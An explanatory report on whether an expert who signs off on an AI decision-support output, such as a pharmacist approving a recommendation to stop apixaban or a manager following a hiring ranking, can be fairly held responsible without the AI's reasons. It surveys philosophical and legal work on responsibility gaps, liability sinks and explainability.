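# What an AI Explanation Must Show Before an Accountable Expert Can Approve the Decision

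## What does an expert answer for when approving an AI's output?

A decision-support system is a computer program that offers a conclusion about a case and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to flag tumours on scans, employers to rank job applicants, and American courts to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For decades the output was a score, a label or a ranked list. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also write a recommendation with reasons attached. Whichever form the output takes, a domain expert with a professional qualification often has to approve it before anyone acts on it. This report uses the term "signer" for the expert who approves an AI output and whom others expect to answer for it.

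Answering for a decision can mean having to justify it to someone with power over you (accountability), being able to say why you made it (answerability), or having to pay when it goes wrong (legal liability). People often use these terms interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about AI.

### Accountability, answerability and liability

In a standard definition from the study of public administration, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior or a professional body (Bovens, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. By this definition, a signer is accountable when others are entitled to ask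 the signer to explain and justify the decision, and can blame or sanction the signer for it.

Answerability is the narrower condition of being able to give one's own reasons for a decision when asked, whether or not the reply could lead to a penalty. A doctor who replies that the software recommended the treatment has given a reason for following the software, but no reason of their own that concerns the patient.

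Someone who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, set out the conditions for liability in common-law countries, where it arises mainly under the law of negligence. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence under vicarious liability.

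*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical case that shows how the three differ. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better diagnostic record than his own classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment comes too late, and the patient dies.

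Lang and colleagues don't discuss the law, but their case can easily be extended to cover it. The radiologist is accountable because his hospital can demand a justification and discipline him if it finds the justification inadequate. He is only partly answerable, because he can explain why he deferred to the system but not why he took the tumour to be benign, when his own reading of the X-ray suggested otherwise. Liability could depend on whether a court finds a breach of duty. It might find none if deferring to a validated system has become accepted practice, and then nobody pays for negligence. If it does find a breach, the hospital will probably pay as his employer, although its managers never looked at the X-ray and have no view about the tumour.

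### The responsibility gap and the human approver

The worry that AI might leave nobody to blame is usually called the responsibility gap, after Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual specifies, we hold the operator responsible for what happens, and otherwise we hold the manufacturer responsible. The manual transfers control to the operator by telling them what the machine will do.

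Machines that learn upset this arrangement because their behaviour comes from data and sometimes keeps changing during use, so no programmer wrote it and no manual can specify it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. A responsibility gap, in this sense, arises when an automated system contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

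One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. This was a sensible trade, even though a false cancer diagnosis harms a healthy person. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and dismisses it because the designers built the machine for places without a senior pathologist. He thinks nobody would need the machine where an expert is available.

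Events have gone against him on that last point. Hospitals now run AI systems beside experts, and the trivial solution has become normal. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, point to guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England that reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional. They also note a commercial motive, since a product that its maker positions as clinical support reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one positioned as diagnostic. A human approver also gives an injured patient an identifiable person to hold to account, unlike a chain of developers, suppliers and purchasers.

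Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Lang and colleagues sort them into two camps. One argues that if a system has passed proper validation and using it is the standard of care, its occasional errors wrong nobody, much as a rare reaction to an approved drug wrongs nobody. The other holds whoever chose to delegate the task responsible, which in the X-ray case means the radiologist. Lang and colleagues think the gaps are real and propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers each voluntarily take on a share of responsibility for harms they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for.

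In practice, liability tends to fall on the person nearest the patient. Lawton and colleagues call that person a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat out of a machine. They attribute this mostly to the cost of litigation. A claimant suing the manufacturer of an AI system has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque product, and the relevant statute in England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and vicarious liability ensures that there is a defendant who can pay.

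*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, fears liability in both directions. A clinician who rejects a sound AI recommendation could face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows a bad recommendation becomes the obvious target for damages. Indemnity removes some of this risk. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English NHS hospitals, confirms in guidance updated in September 2026 that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI. But indemnity only settles who pays. Lawton and colleagues observe that the employer's vicarious liability still depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault.

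The same thing has happened outside medicine, with criminal penalties. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was in the car to take over if it failed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (Brand, 2026). Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

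They also offer a test for whether a duty belongs with a person. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. Human approval looks weakest on achievability. An approver who has no practical means of telling a good output from a bad one can be named on the claim form but does little to close the gap. Whether such means must include the system's own reasons is a further philosophical question.

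### What a signature can assert

An attestation is a signed or recorded statement in which a person vouches for a conclusion. Approving an AI's output is an attestation of some kind, but an "approve" button seldom specifies what the person is vouching for.

An expert who signs off on an AI's output asserts at least that they saw it. A computer log can establish that much, and a court or hospital can use it to find out whom to call. The expert may also be asserting that they believe the conclusion is correct, but they can sincerely believe this without opening the patient's file, because the system is usually right. The most demanding assertion is that they compared the output with evidence about the case and would have rejected it if the evidence had pointed the other way. An expert who has done this can answer later questions by discussing the patient.

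These assertions do not always build on one another. The deferential radiologist saw the output and checked it, since he had read the X-ray himself, but he could not truthfully sign that he agreed with it. He approved an action based on a conclusion he did not share, and an ordinary approval record would look the same if he had shared it.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, whatever the cause. One cause is automation bias, which Lawton and colleagues describe as crediting the machine with more intelligence than it warrants. But a careful signer misled by a plausible explanation has also overrelied, and so has the radiologist, although deferring to the more accurate system may have been a reasonable policy. This definition is awkward for anyone auditing signatures, because a signer who approves everything unread does not overrely when the system happens to be right, even if every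 signature falsely claims a check.

### An invented case and six kinds of explanation

The following case is invented. A 74-year-old man on a hospital ward takes the anticoagulant apixaban, which slows blood clotting. He takes it because he has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Overnight, an AI system reads his electronic record and recommends stopping the drug because of a risk of bleeding. Under the hospital's rules, a pharmacist must approve the change before it takes effect. She has never met the patient. She can open his record and telephone the ward, but other orders are waiting.

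If she approves a wrong recommendation, the man loses his protection against a stroke, but if she rejects a correct one, he may bleed seriously. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *بريطانيا* (2026) that Medical Protection's warnings have included an example of the opposite error, in which a system wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, and the patient bleeds badly enough to need surgery and intensive care.

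The explanation beside the words "stop apixaban" on the pharmacist's screen partly determines what she can truthfully attest. Designers can choose from several kinds of explanation. The examples below, like the patient, are invented.

| Kind of explanation | What it gives the signer | Example on the pharmacist's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input weighed in the output | "Falling haemoglobin: 45%. Kidney function: 30%. Age: 10%. Other inputs: 15%." |
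| Counterfactual | A change to the inputs that would have changed the output | "With stable haemoglobin, the recommendation would be to continue." |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | "Five patients with similar results stayed on the drug; three bled." |
| Rationale | Reasons in ordinary language, usually from the model itself | "His haemoglobin is falling, which may mean a hidden bleed, and apixaban would make that worse." |
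| Cited sources | Documents or record entries offered in support | A link to Tuesday's blood test and to a paragraph of the hospital's guideline |
| Confidence score | An estimate of how likely the output is to be correct | "Confidence: 87%." |

Older scoring systems tend to come with attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases or a confidence figure. Language models more often come with rationales and citations, and one product may combine several of these.

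A designer could also leave the recommendation out. Lawton and colleagues suggest systems that predict the outcome of each option and leave the choice to the clinician and the patient. The pharmacist would then see the estimated risks of stroke and bleeding with and without the drug, and would have no recommendation to approve. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would more readily accept liability for a decision in which they have "genuine understanding and agency". They base this on professional experience and report no trial of it.

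### What people expect of explanations

Most people who have considered the question seem to think that an overseer needs an explanation. In 2025 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy, asked an international panel of academics and practitioners to react to a deliberately provocative statement: "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Many of them feared that without explanations human overseers would end up rubber-stamping. One panellist, Richard Benjamins, argued that because AI systems make errors, it would be unprofessional for a doctor to adopt a machine's diagnosis without understanding the grounds for it. Another, Yan Chow, argued that when an overseer disagrees with a system and has no explanation, human intuition is set against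 a black box, as it was for the deferential radiologist.

Lay people also expect reasons. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using descriptions adapted from real bail cases in Florida. Either an AI system or a human advised on the bail decision in the first experiment and made it in the second. Participants expected a justification from both the AI and the human, in both roles.

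Both findings concern what people believe explanations are for, and neither project measured whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. The 77% also includes people with different opinions. Several panellists valued explanations for fairness and due process, or because developers need them to find faults. Someone could reject the statement for those reasons and still doubt that explanations help the overseer at all. Among those who do think the overseer needs explanations, some may be making a moral claim about who can fairly be blamed, and others a factual claim about catching errors. Asking only whether people agree cannot separate these claims, and the factual one could be false even if the moral one is true.

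## Must the expert know the AI's reasons to be responsible for the decision?

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that an expert who approves an AI's recommendation often doesn't deserve blame for the result unless the expert had an explanation of that recommendation. They have moral blame in mind, the kind that makes anger at a person appropriate, and they leave legal liability aside. They also want more than answerability, because someone can give reasons for a decision without being a fair target of anger. Their argument goes as follows:

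1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person who deserves the blame.
2. The people who built, certified or bought the system often don't deserve it.
3. A human should therefore make the final decision, with the AI only recommending.
4. That human deserves blame only if they were in a position to know what they were doing, under the description that matters morally.
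5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, they often were not in that position.

If all this is right, the human needs an explanation at the time of the decision.

### Why there should be someone to blame

Baum and colleagues' running example is a company whose automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last because she is a Black woman. They give two reasons for wanting someone April can blame. A manager who risks blame has an incentive to take care, and April can reasonably want somebody to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. They also compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for the harm to April, she is in the same moral position as Berta, which seems wrong because people set up and used the system that harmed her.

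Baum and colleagues grant that an honest account and an expression of regret from an answerable person would help April, but they think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. They would accept a responsibility gap for film recommendations, where little is at stake, and for self-driving cars, if the cars clearly outperformed human drivers and emergencies left no time to explain anything to a person. Their argument is about serious decisions that leave time to think, and most decisions that doctors, recruiters and officials sign are of this kind.

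### Why the developers may not deserve it

A developer is indirectly responsible for a harm if they are to blame for an earlier failing that led to it, such as a skipped test. Baum and colleagues doubt that we can usually find such a failing. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer, the supplier of its laser sensor and the operating company have all contributed, and it may be impossible to tell who in which firm was at fault. Bias can also escape careful testing, since developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and a bias may appear only when several characteristics combine. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt's summary of the argument for general readers, gives the hypothetical example of a company that bought its system because a trusted independent body had certified it as free of bias. Finally, the system might be the least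 biased that anyone could build, in which case it could still wrong April even though its developers were not at fault.

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, find this view too pessimistic. They argue that clinical AI spreads responsibility over more people, and that a gap in responsibility opens only when institutions manage the spread badly. German hospitals already divide responsibility. The head physician answers for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can still sue the attending physician for malpractice. Bleher and Braun also cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who points out that we hold pet owners responsible for damage they neither controlled nor foresaw.

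The pet example works better for compensation than for blame. If a gentle dog unexpectedly bites a visitor, the owner should pay, but the visitor has little reason to resent the owner as he would someone who had set the dog on him. Since Baum and colleagues are looking for a fair target of resentment, they can accept what Tigard says about pets. The case of the best possible system is harder for them to answer. If everyone who built and bought it acted well, it's not obvious why there must be someone else to blame. An employer should add a human approver because the approver might prevent the wrong. If the employer adds one mainly to have someone to blame, the employer has created a liability sink.

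Baum and colleagues recommend a "human in the loop", a person who sees each recommendation and makes the decision. This person is easy to identify and has the chance to refuse. They call this one good way to secure responsibility, allow that there may be others, and say that the person's presence alone is not enough.

### What Herbert knows when he rejects April

The fourth step rests on what philosophers call the epistemic condition on responsibility. In Baum and colleagues' version, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have sufficient epistemic access to it. They must at least be in a position to know the action under the relevant descriptions, since one action can have many. Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and, through a fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows she is flipping a switch and turning on a light, but she has no way of knowing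 she is electrocuting anyone, so she isn't to blame for the electrocution.

Herbert is a human resources manager who makes the final hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Because of a bias against Black women, the system recommends rejecting April, but it gives no explanation. The system is accredited, so Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased, and he follows its advice. He knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for the discrimination, either directly or through earlier carelessness.

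Suppose Herbert now gets an explanation with the recommendation. If it shows that April's race and gender drove the recommendation, he can know that following it would be discriminatory. More realistically, the explanation might list her university, hobbies and postcode. These can act as proxies, which are data that look innocent but correlate with race. Herbert might notice that the university is a historically Black college and that the postcode belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system rated similar candidates. He may never be certain, but he can now know that the rejection could well be discriminatory. Baum and colleagues admit that this depends on Herbert knowing that such systems can discriminate. If he doesn't, the blame may belong to whoever failed to train him.

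The case depends heavily on Herbert's good grounds for trusting the system. Without them, he would know that he was rejecting an applicant for reasons he couldn't see, on the advice of a kind of system that sometimes discriminates. We blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend for taking the risk, even though he doesn't know that a car is coming. A signer who knows the risks of unexplained advice and approves it anyway may likewise deserve blame for taking the risk, though not for deliberate discrimination. A missing explanation therefore doesn't always excuse the signer, and it is sometimes a reason to refuse to sign.

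Accounts of responsibility also differ on what the signer must know. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the epistemic condition as requiring sufficient knowledge of how the system functions, whereas Baum and colleagues ask about the person's knowledge of their own action. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. The pharmacist deciding whether to stop a patient's apixaban could understand neural networks in detail without knowing whether he is bleeding, or she could see from his record that he is bleeding while knowing nothing about neural networks.

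### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself. He puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. He knows that a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but also that such systems can have hidden bugs and biases.

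The system may be biased against April, or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, for example that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which is true, so Baum and colleagues call his decision arbitrary whatever he decides. He cannot competently pursue any goal through this decision. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know whether hiring April would do that.

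Unexplained advice therefore creates a dilemma. If the system agrees with Herbert, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the advice is pointless because he would have made the same decision without it. If the system disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, the advice might improve his decision, but he has no basis for choosing between it and his own view. Baum and colleagues conclude that in many such disagreements Herbert can bear direct responsibility only if he has a suitable explanation.

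The dilemma leaves out some uses of unexplained advice. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) compares one of them to using a spellchecker. The program flags a word, and the writer can see that the spelling is wrong without knowing how the program works. Similarly, an AI system might suggest a diagnosis that a doctor had overlooked but can confirm from her own knowledge. Herbert could treat the disagreement as a prompt to reread April's application. He is back in the position that Baum and colleagues describe only if rereading it doesn't settle the matter.

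A rule can also settle a disagreement without anyone comparing reasons. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. Herbert could follow a similar rule and interview four people instead of three. This works when a further look takes little time and effort, but not when only one person can have the job.

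Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert can sometimes make the choice less arbitrary by going by track records. Suppose, with invented figures, that the question is yes or no, that the system is right 90% of the time and Herbert 80%, and that their errors are independent. The system alone will be right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and Herbert alone in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so they will disagree in 26%. If Herbert gives way in every disagreement, he will be right in 18 out of 26 of them, or about 69%, so the policy is sensible and hard to call arbitrary.

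Baum and colleagues answer that the two records may be equally good, in which case the same calculation gives 50%. They add that in hiring there may be no usable record at all, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Even with better data, a track record may help Herbert pick good candidates, but he can't tell from it whether this particular rejection is discriminatory. It therefore addresses the worry about arbitrary decisions but not the original worry about April. If he signed, he would be vouching for the system's record rather than for anything he had found out about her.

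### What a reason explanation contains

Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs a reason explanation, which states which facts the system treated as counting for or against its recommendation, and how strongly. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between normative reasons, which are facts that really do favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are whatever the agent acted on, whether or not it was true or relevant. Someone who eats spinach because they wrongly think it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason with no normative reason behind it. Since systems make mistakes, an explanation should give the system's motivating reasons, and Herbert should judge whether they are good. A "reason" here is just information that played a certain role in producing the output, so the system doesn't have to be aware of anything.

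With such an explanation, Herbert can work out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. In a disagreement of fact, they have different information. If the explanation states that April has less experience than the others, he can look at her CV again. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same facts but give them different weights or roles. Perhaps Herbert counts each of April's strengths separately in her favour, while the system treats their combination as a sign that she won't stay.

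The pharmacist could use the same distinction. Suppose her screen shows that falling haemoglobin counted strongly for stopping apixaban and that the risk of stroke counted moderately against. She would disagree about a fact if she found that the latest blood sample came from another patient. Or she might accept the figures but know that the man had a hip operation on Monday, which could explain the fall without any hidden bleed. She would then disagree about a relation, since an operation can make falling haemoglobin a weaker reason to stop the drug.

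Counterfactual explanations can leave these roles unclear. Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and that the system reports it would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The bribe might count directly against her as a sign of poor character, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. Herbert, whom they now imagine as having low moral character, agrees that the bribe cancels the credit, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. The counterfactual doesn't show him which point he disputes. A reason explanation would, and if he then hired April for her connections, he would be fully responsible for that decision, even if it was a bad one.

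The objection to counterfactuals is less serious than it looks, since a second counterfactual could separate the two roles, for instance by showing how the system would rate April if she had a degree from another university. Baum and colleagues claim only that counterfactuals make resolving a disagreement harder. A bigger difficulty is producing reason explanations at all. A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason, or its reasons may be hidden or too complex for people to understand. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar cases and taking the reasons from that model. LIME, a widely used method for explaining individual outputs, already approximates complex models in this way. They leave open how many reasons to show and how to present them, which are questions for experiments.

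### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for reasons is a mistake. Buijsman discusses London (2019), who argues that choosing a less accurate medical system because it is easier to explain leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He also discusses Durán and Jongsma (2021), who defend a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On their view, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system calculated it. Good test scores alone don't meet their standard, so a program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail however well it scored, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

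This is a good argument for letting Herbert believe what a reliable system recommends, but it does little to show that he is responsible when the system is wrong. It strengthens his excuse, because the more reliable the system is, the better his grounds for trusting it and the less he is to blame for the rare case in which it discriminates. A reliabilist could accept this and side with the philosophers who think that the occasional errors of a validated system don't wrong anyone. Baum and colleagues would have to fall back on their claim that April deserves someone to blame. So the disagreement is about the first step of the argument, and evidence about accuracy can't settle it.

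Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman also discusses, argues more specifically that we can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outputs across groups, and correct it without explaining any of those outputs. That seems right for common patterns of bias. It is less helpful for rare ones, which overall statistics can hide, and it gives Herbert no information about why the system ranked April where it did.

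In his own reply, Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but denies that accurate systems reliably produce good ones, because people also have to use the advice well. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mainly because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. Explanations might help people know when to defer to the system, though Buijsman admits that most existing explanation methods have made little difference in experiments. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

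### Drugs, instruments and human minds

London points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't say why lithium stabilises mood. This suggests that if doctors can responsibly prescribe lithium, they can also responsibly follow an AI system that has passed equally good tests.

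Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that he has unstable moods, what the trials found, and whether their subjects resembled him. With an opaque system, she might learn that a treatment has a good chance of working but not which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this debate and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They side mostly with London. They argue that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a system's training data, as she would with the subjects of a clinical trial. This narrows the gap Chan describes but doesn't close it, because Chan's point is that the doctor still wouldn't know whether the system gave any weight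 to the features she had compared.

The analogy also leaves out what the AI is used for. A doctor decides whether to prescribe lithium, and she combines a blood test result with other evidence to reach a conclusion. An AI output such as "Stop apixaban" is already a conclusion, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The comparison is fair when the output is one finding among several, but much weaker when it takes the place of the decision.

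Blackman and Veerapen pose a dilemma that supports the opposite conclusion from Baum and colleagues' dilemma. Either a doctor has other knowledge to choose a treatment with, in which case she can explain her choice to the patient without the AI's reasons, or she has none, in which case she couldn't assess the AI's explanation anyway. Herbert falls between these options because he knows enough to check a claim about April's experience but not enough to be sure who is right. Most experts who receive advice on a hard case are in the same position, and an explanation is most useful to them.

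People also accuse those who demand explanations from AI of a double standard, because human reasoning is opaque too. Doctors often can't say exactly how they recognised a disease, and patients routinely accept treatment for conditions whose cause is unknown. Buijsman answers that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to assess, and that we probably keep explaining important decisions, despite the work it takes, because doing so improves the decisions.

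The charge counts against anyone who demands a complete account of what happens inside a model, because no doctor could give such an account of her own brain. It is weaker against Baum and colleagues, who want the system to give the sort of reasons a colleague would give and accept that human explanations only roughly approximate complex processes. To be consistent, a critic would have to say that Herbert also doesn't need reasons when a human colleague disagrees with him about April.

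### When the signer can check the output directly

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations add no ethical value when somebody can verify the output independently. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, the doctor will order a biopsy, which is much better evidence than a description of the mole's edges. Researchers might learn something new about cancer from an explanation of the classification, but according to Robbins, it gives the doctor no more control over the diagnosis than the biopsy already does.

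This is persuasive for positive results, but doctors don't biopsy every mole that a system calls harmless. The deferential radiologist didn't recommend a biopsy for his patient's tumour either, and nobody verified the system's output, although it was verifiable in principle. Before approving a decision, the signer needs to know whether a check is practical, and an explanation could help them decide when to order one.

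Hiring is different again, because even a successful employee may not have been the best applicant. Robbins agrees that someone using an opaque system would need more information in such cases, but he thinks current methods can't provide it. He means methods such as LIME and SHAP, which use one model to explain another after the fact and produce feature attributions. He compares them to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone without speaking to its members. Even if such a method correctly identified a criterion, Herbert would still need to know whether it was a good one.

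Peters (2024), however, points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that LIME and SHAP can show whether features such as race or gender unduly affected an output. Robbins replies that race probably won't be among the inputs, and that a model may use combinations of proxies that no human would recognise. Both can be right, since an explanation that highlights April's postcode gives Herbert a reason to investigate, but one that lists only her grades and experience does not rule out discrimination. For decisions that call for explanations, Robbins recommends using models whose steps people can follow, such as decision trees, instead of opaque ones.

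Buijsman instead suggests changing how work is divided between people and the AI. He describes an experimental system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that proposes hypotheses and further tests. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. He also describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who see no AI assessment. If an employee rejects a claim, the customer can ask that employee why. In both arrangements, somebody can give reasons for the decision without knowing the AI's reasons. This is a serious problem for any claim that responsibility always requires knowing the AI's reasons. Baum and colleagues avoid it only because their argument is about people who must accept or reject a recommendation.

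### What the patient is owed

The arguments so far concern what would make blame fair to the expert. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also considers the people affected by a decision, and argues that they may demand reasons for it. On this view, an expert might need an explanation to pass on to them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that manages hospital admissions. If nobody can see the logic behind its judgements, staff may struggle to explain to a patient why the hospital admitted someone else.

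Chan makes the strongest claim about doctors, arguing that effective and respectful care requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, even if the AI is reliable. A patient who receives bad news may refuse to believe it until a doctor can explain how she reached the diagnosis. A patient choosing between treatments needs advice that fits his own priorities, such as whether he would accept pain for a longer life. Patients who understand why they are taking a drug may also be more willing to put up with its side effects. But Chan would let doctors use an opaque system when they can confirm its suggestion independently, or when a patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose, provided the patient gives informed consent.

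Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has only ever required an explanation of risks and benefits, not of mechanisms. This seems right about consent, and it shows that a doctor can meet her duty without knowing how a model works. But it doesn't fully answer Chan, because patients also ask why a treatment is right for them. The man on apixaban may want to know why the hospital is stopping a drug that protects him from a stroke. "Your blood count is falling and you may be bleeding" is a proper answer, whether the pharmacist got it from the AI's explanation or from the patient's record, but "The system is usually right" is not.

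### Taking responsibility at will

Even if an expert isn't responsible for an AI's error, perhaps they can choose to take responsibility for it. Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can do this by declaring it, much as a person gives permission by consenting. In his view, the responsibility they take on is answerability, and they can take it on before or after the harm. He rejects the suggestion that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Lang and colleagues' proposal for sharing out responsibility voluntarily is broadly similar.

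If Kiener is right, the epistemic condition need not prevent Herbert from taking responsibility, because it governs blame and Kiener isn't claiming that anyone can volunteer for blame. April could then turn to Herbert, who could apologise, look into what happened and press the company to fix the system. But answerability requires reasons that justify the decision, not just a causal account of how it came about. If Herbert promised to answer to April, she would be entitled to ask him for those reasons, but the promise wouldn't give him any, and he might be able to tell her only that he trusted the system. It is also doubtful how freely he could make such a promise if his employer required him to approve the system's recommendations.

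## How does signing a traceable conclusion differ from signing an untraceable one?

A traceable conclusion comes with steps from the evidence to the result that the signer can follow and test, while an untraceable one comes with only the output and perhaps the system's track record. An expert can honestly approve either, but she can't truthfully make the same claims about both.

### Two meanings of "traceable"

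Some people call a conclusion traceable if the signer can test the support for it, and others if it comes with a record of how the model reached it. A conclusion can meet one definition without meeting the other.

Suppose the pharmacist reads on her screen that the man's falling haemoglobin may mean a hidden bleed, which apixaban would make worse. She can look up his blood results, ask whether anything else explains the fall, and check what the drug does. If the steps hold, they support stopping apixaban, even if the model actually based its recommendation on some pattern in the nursing notes. If an engineer instead gave her a file of every multiplication the model performed, she would have a perfect record of how it reached the recommendation, but she couldn't use it to check anything about the patient.

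As defined above, a conclusion is traceable if it has the kind of support shown on her screen. A record of how the system reached the conclusion has other uses. Engineers need one to find out why a system keeps making the same mistake, and Herbert would like one to learn whether April's race influenced the system.

Ng and Ng, in a newspaper column about AI in professional work, treat the two meanings as one. They note that a reviewer could once ask the person who prepared the work how they had reached a figure. An AI system can answer the same question, but its answer is another generated output, which may describe a plausible way to reach the figure rather than the way the system reached it. They compare the reviewer to a chef who has to approve a finished dish by tasting it, without knowing what went into it.

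The comparison is only partly fair. A plausible argument for stopping apixaban is a good argument if every step passes the pharmacist's tests, however the model produced it. But Ng and Ng are right that something is lost, because a colleague who prepared the work would also have thought about the patient, and now the pharmacist may be the only person who has.

### Three statements a signer can make

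If the pharmacist signs a traceable conclusion, she can say that she followed the steps and they hold, which she can't say about an untraceable one. This means she checked that the blood results belong to this patient, the fall is real, a bleed is the likely cause, and stopping the drug is the right response. An investigator can later go through the same steps. The pharmacist is at fault if she skipped one, or if one fails in a way that a competent pharmacist would have noticed.

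An expert who signs a conclusion isn't at fault just because it was false. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that the proof was flawed but mathematicians accepted it for over a decade. Anyone who vouched for it in those years made a mistake, but if the whole field missed the flaw, calling them careless would be harsh.

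Alternatively, she could say, "I confirmed the result by other means." This doesn't require the system to show any steps. She could ignore the explanation, phone the ward, and ask for a repeat blood test and an examination for bleeding. She would be at fault if her check could not have exposed the error, for example if she only reread a mislabelled blood result or asked another AI system that reads the same record. She would also be at fault if she confirmed something other than the result. A doctor on the ward might find that the patient is bleeding slightly, but that doesn't show that the patient should stop the drug altogether.

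If the conclusion is untraceable and the pharmacist has no time for a separate check, she can say at most that the system is reliable on cases like this and that she sees no sign that this one is an exception. Those who think tested reliability is enough would have her say this. She is at fault if she had no good evidence of reliability, for example because the hospital tested the system only on patients who had not had surgery, or because the supplier has since changed the model. She is also at fault if she overlooked a sign that a competent pharmacist would have recognised, such as the hip operation on Monday. The deferential radiologist would have struggled to say that he saw no sign of an exception, because his own reading of the X-ray disagreed with the system's. That was only a weak sign, since he had lost such disagreements before.

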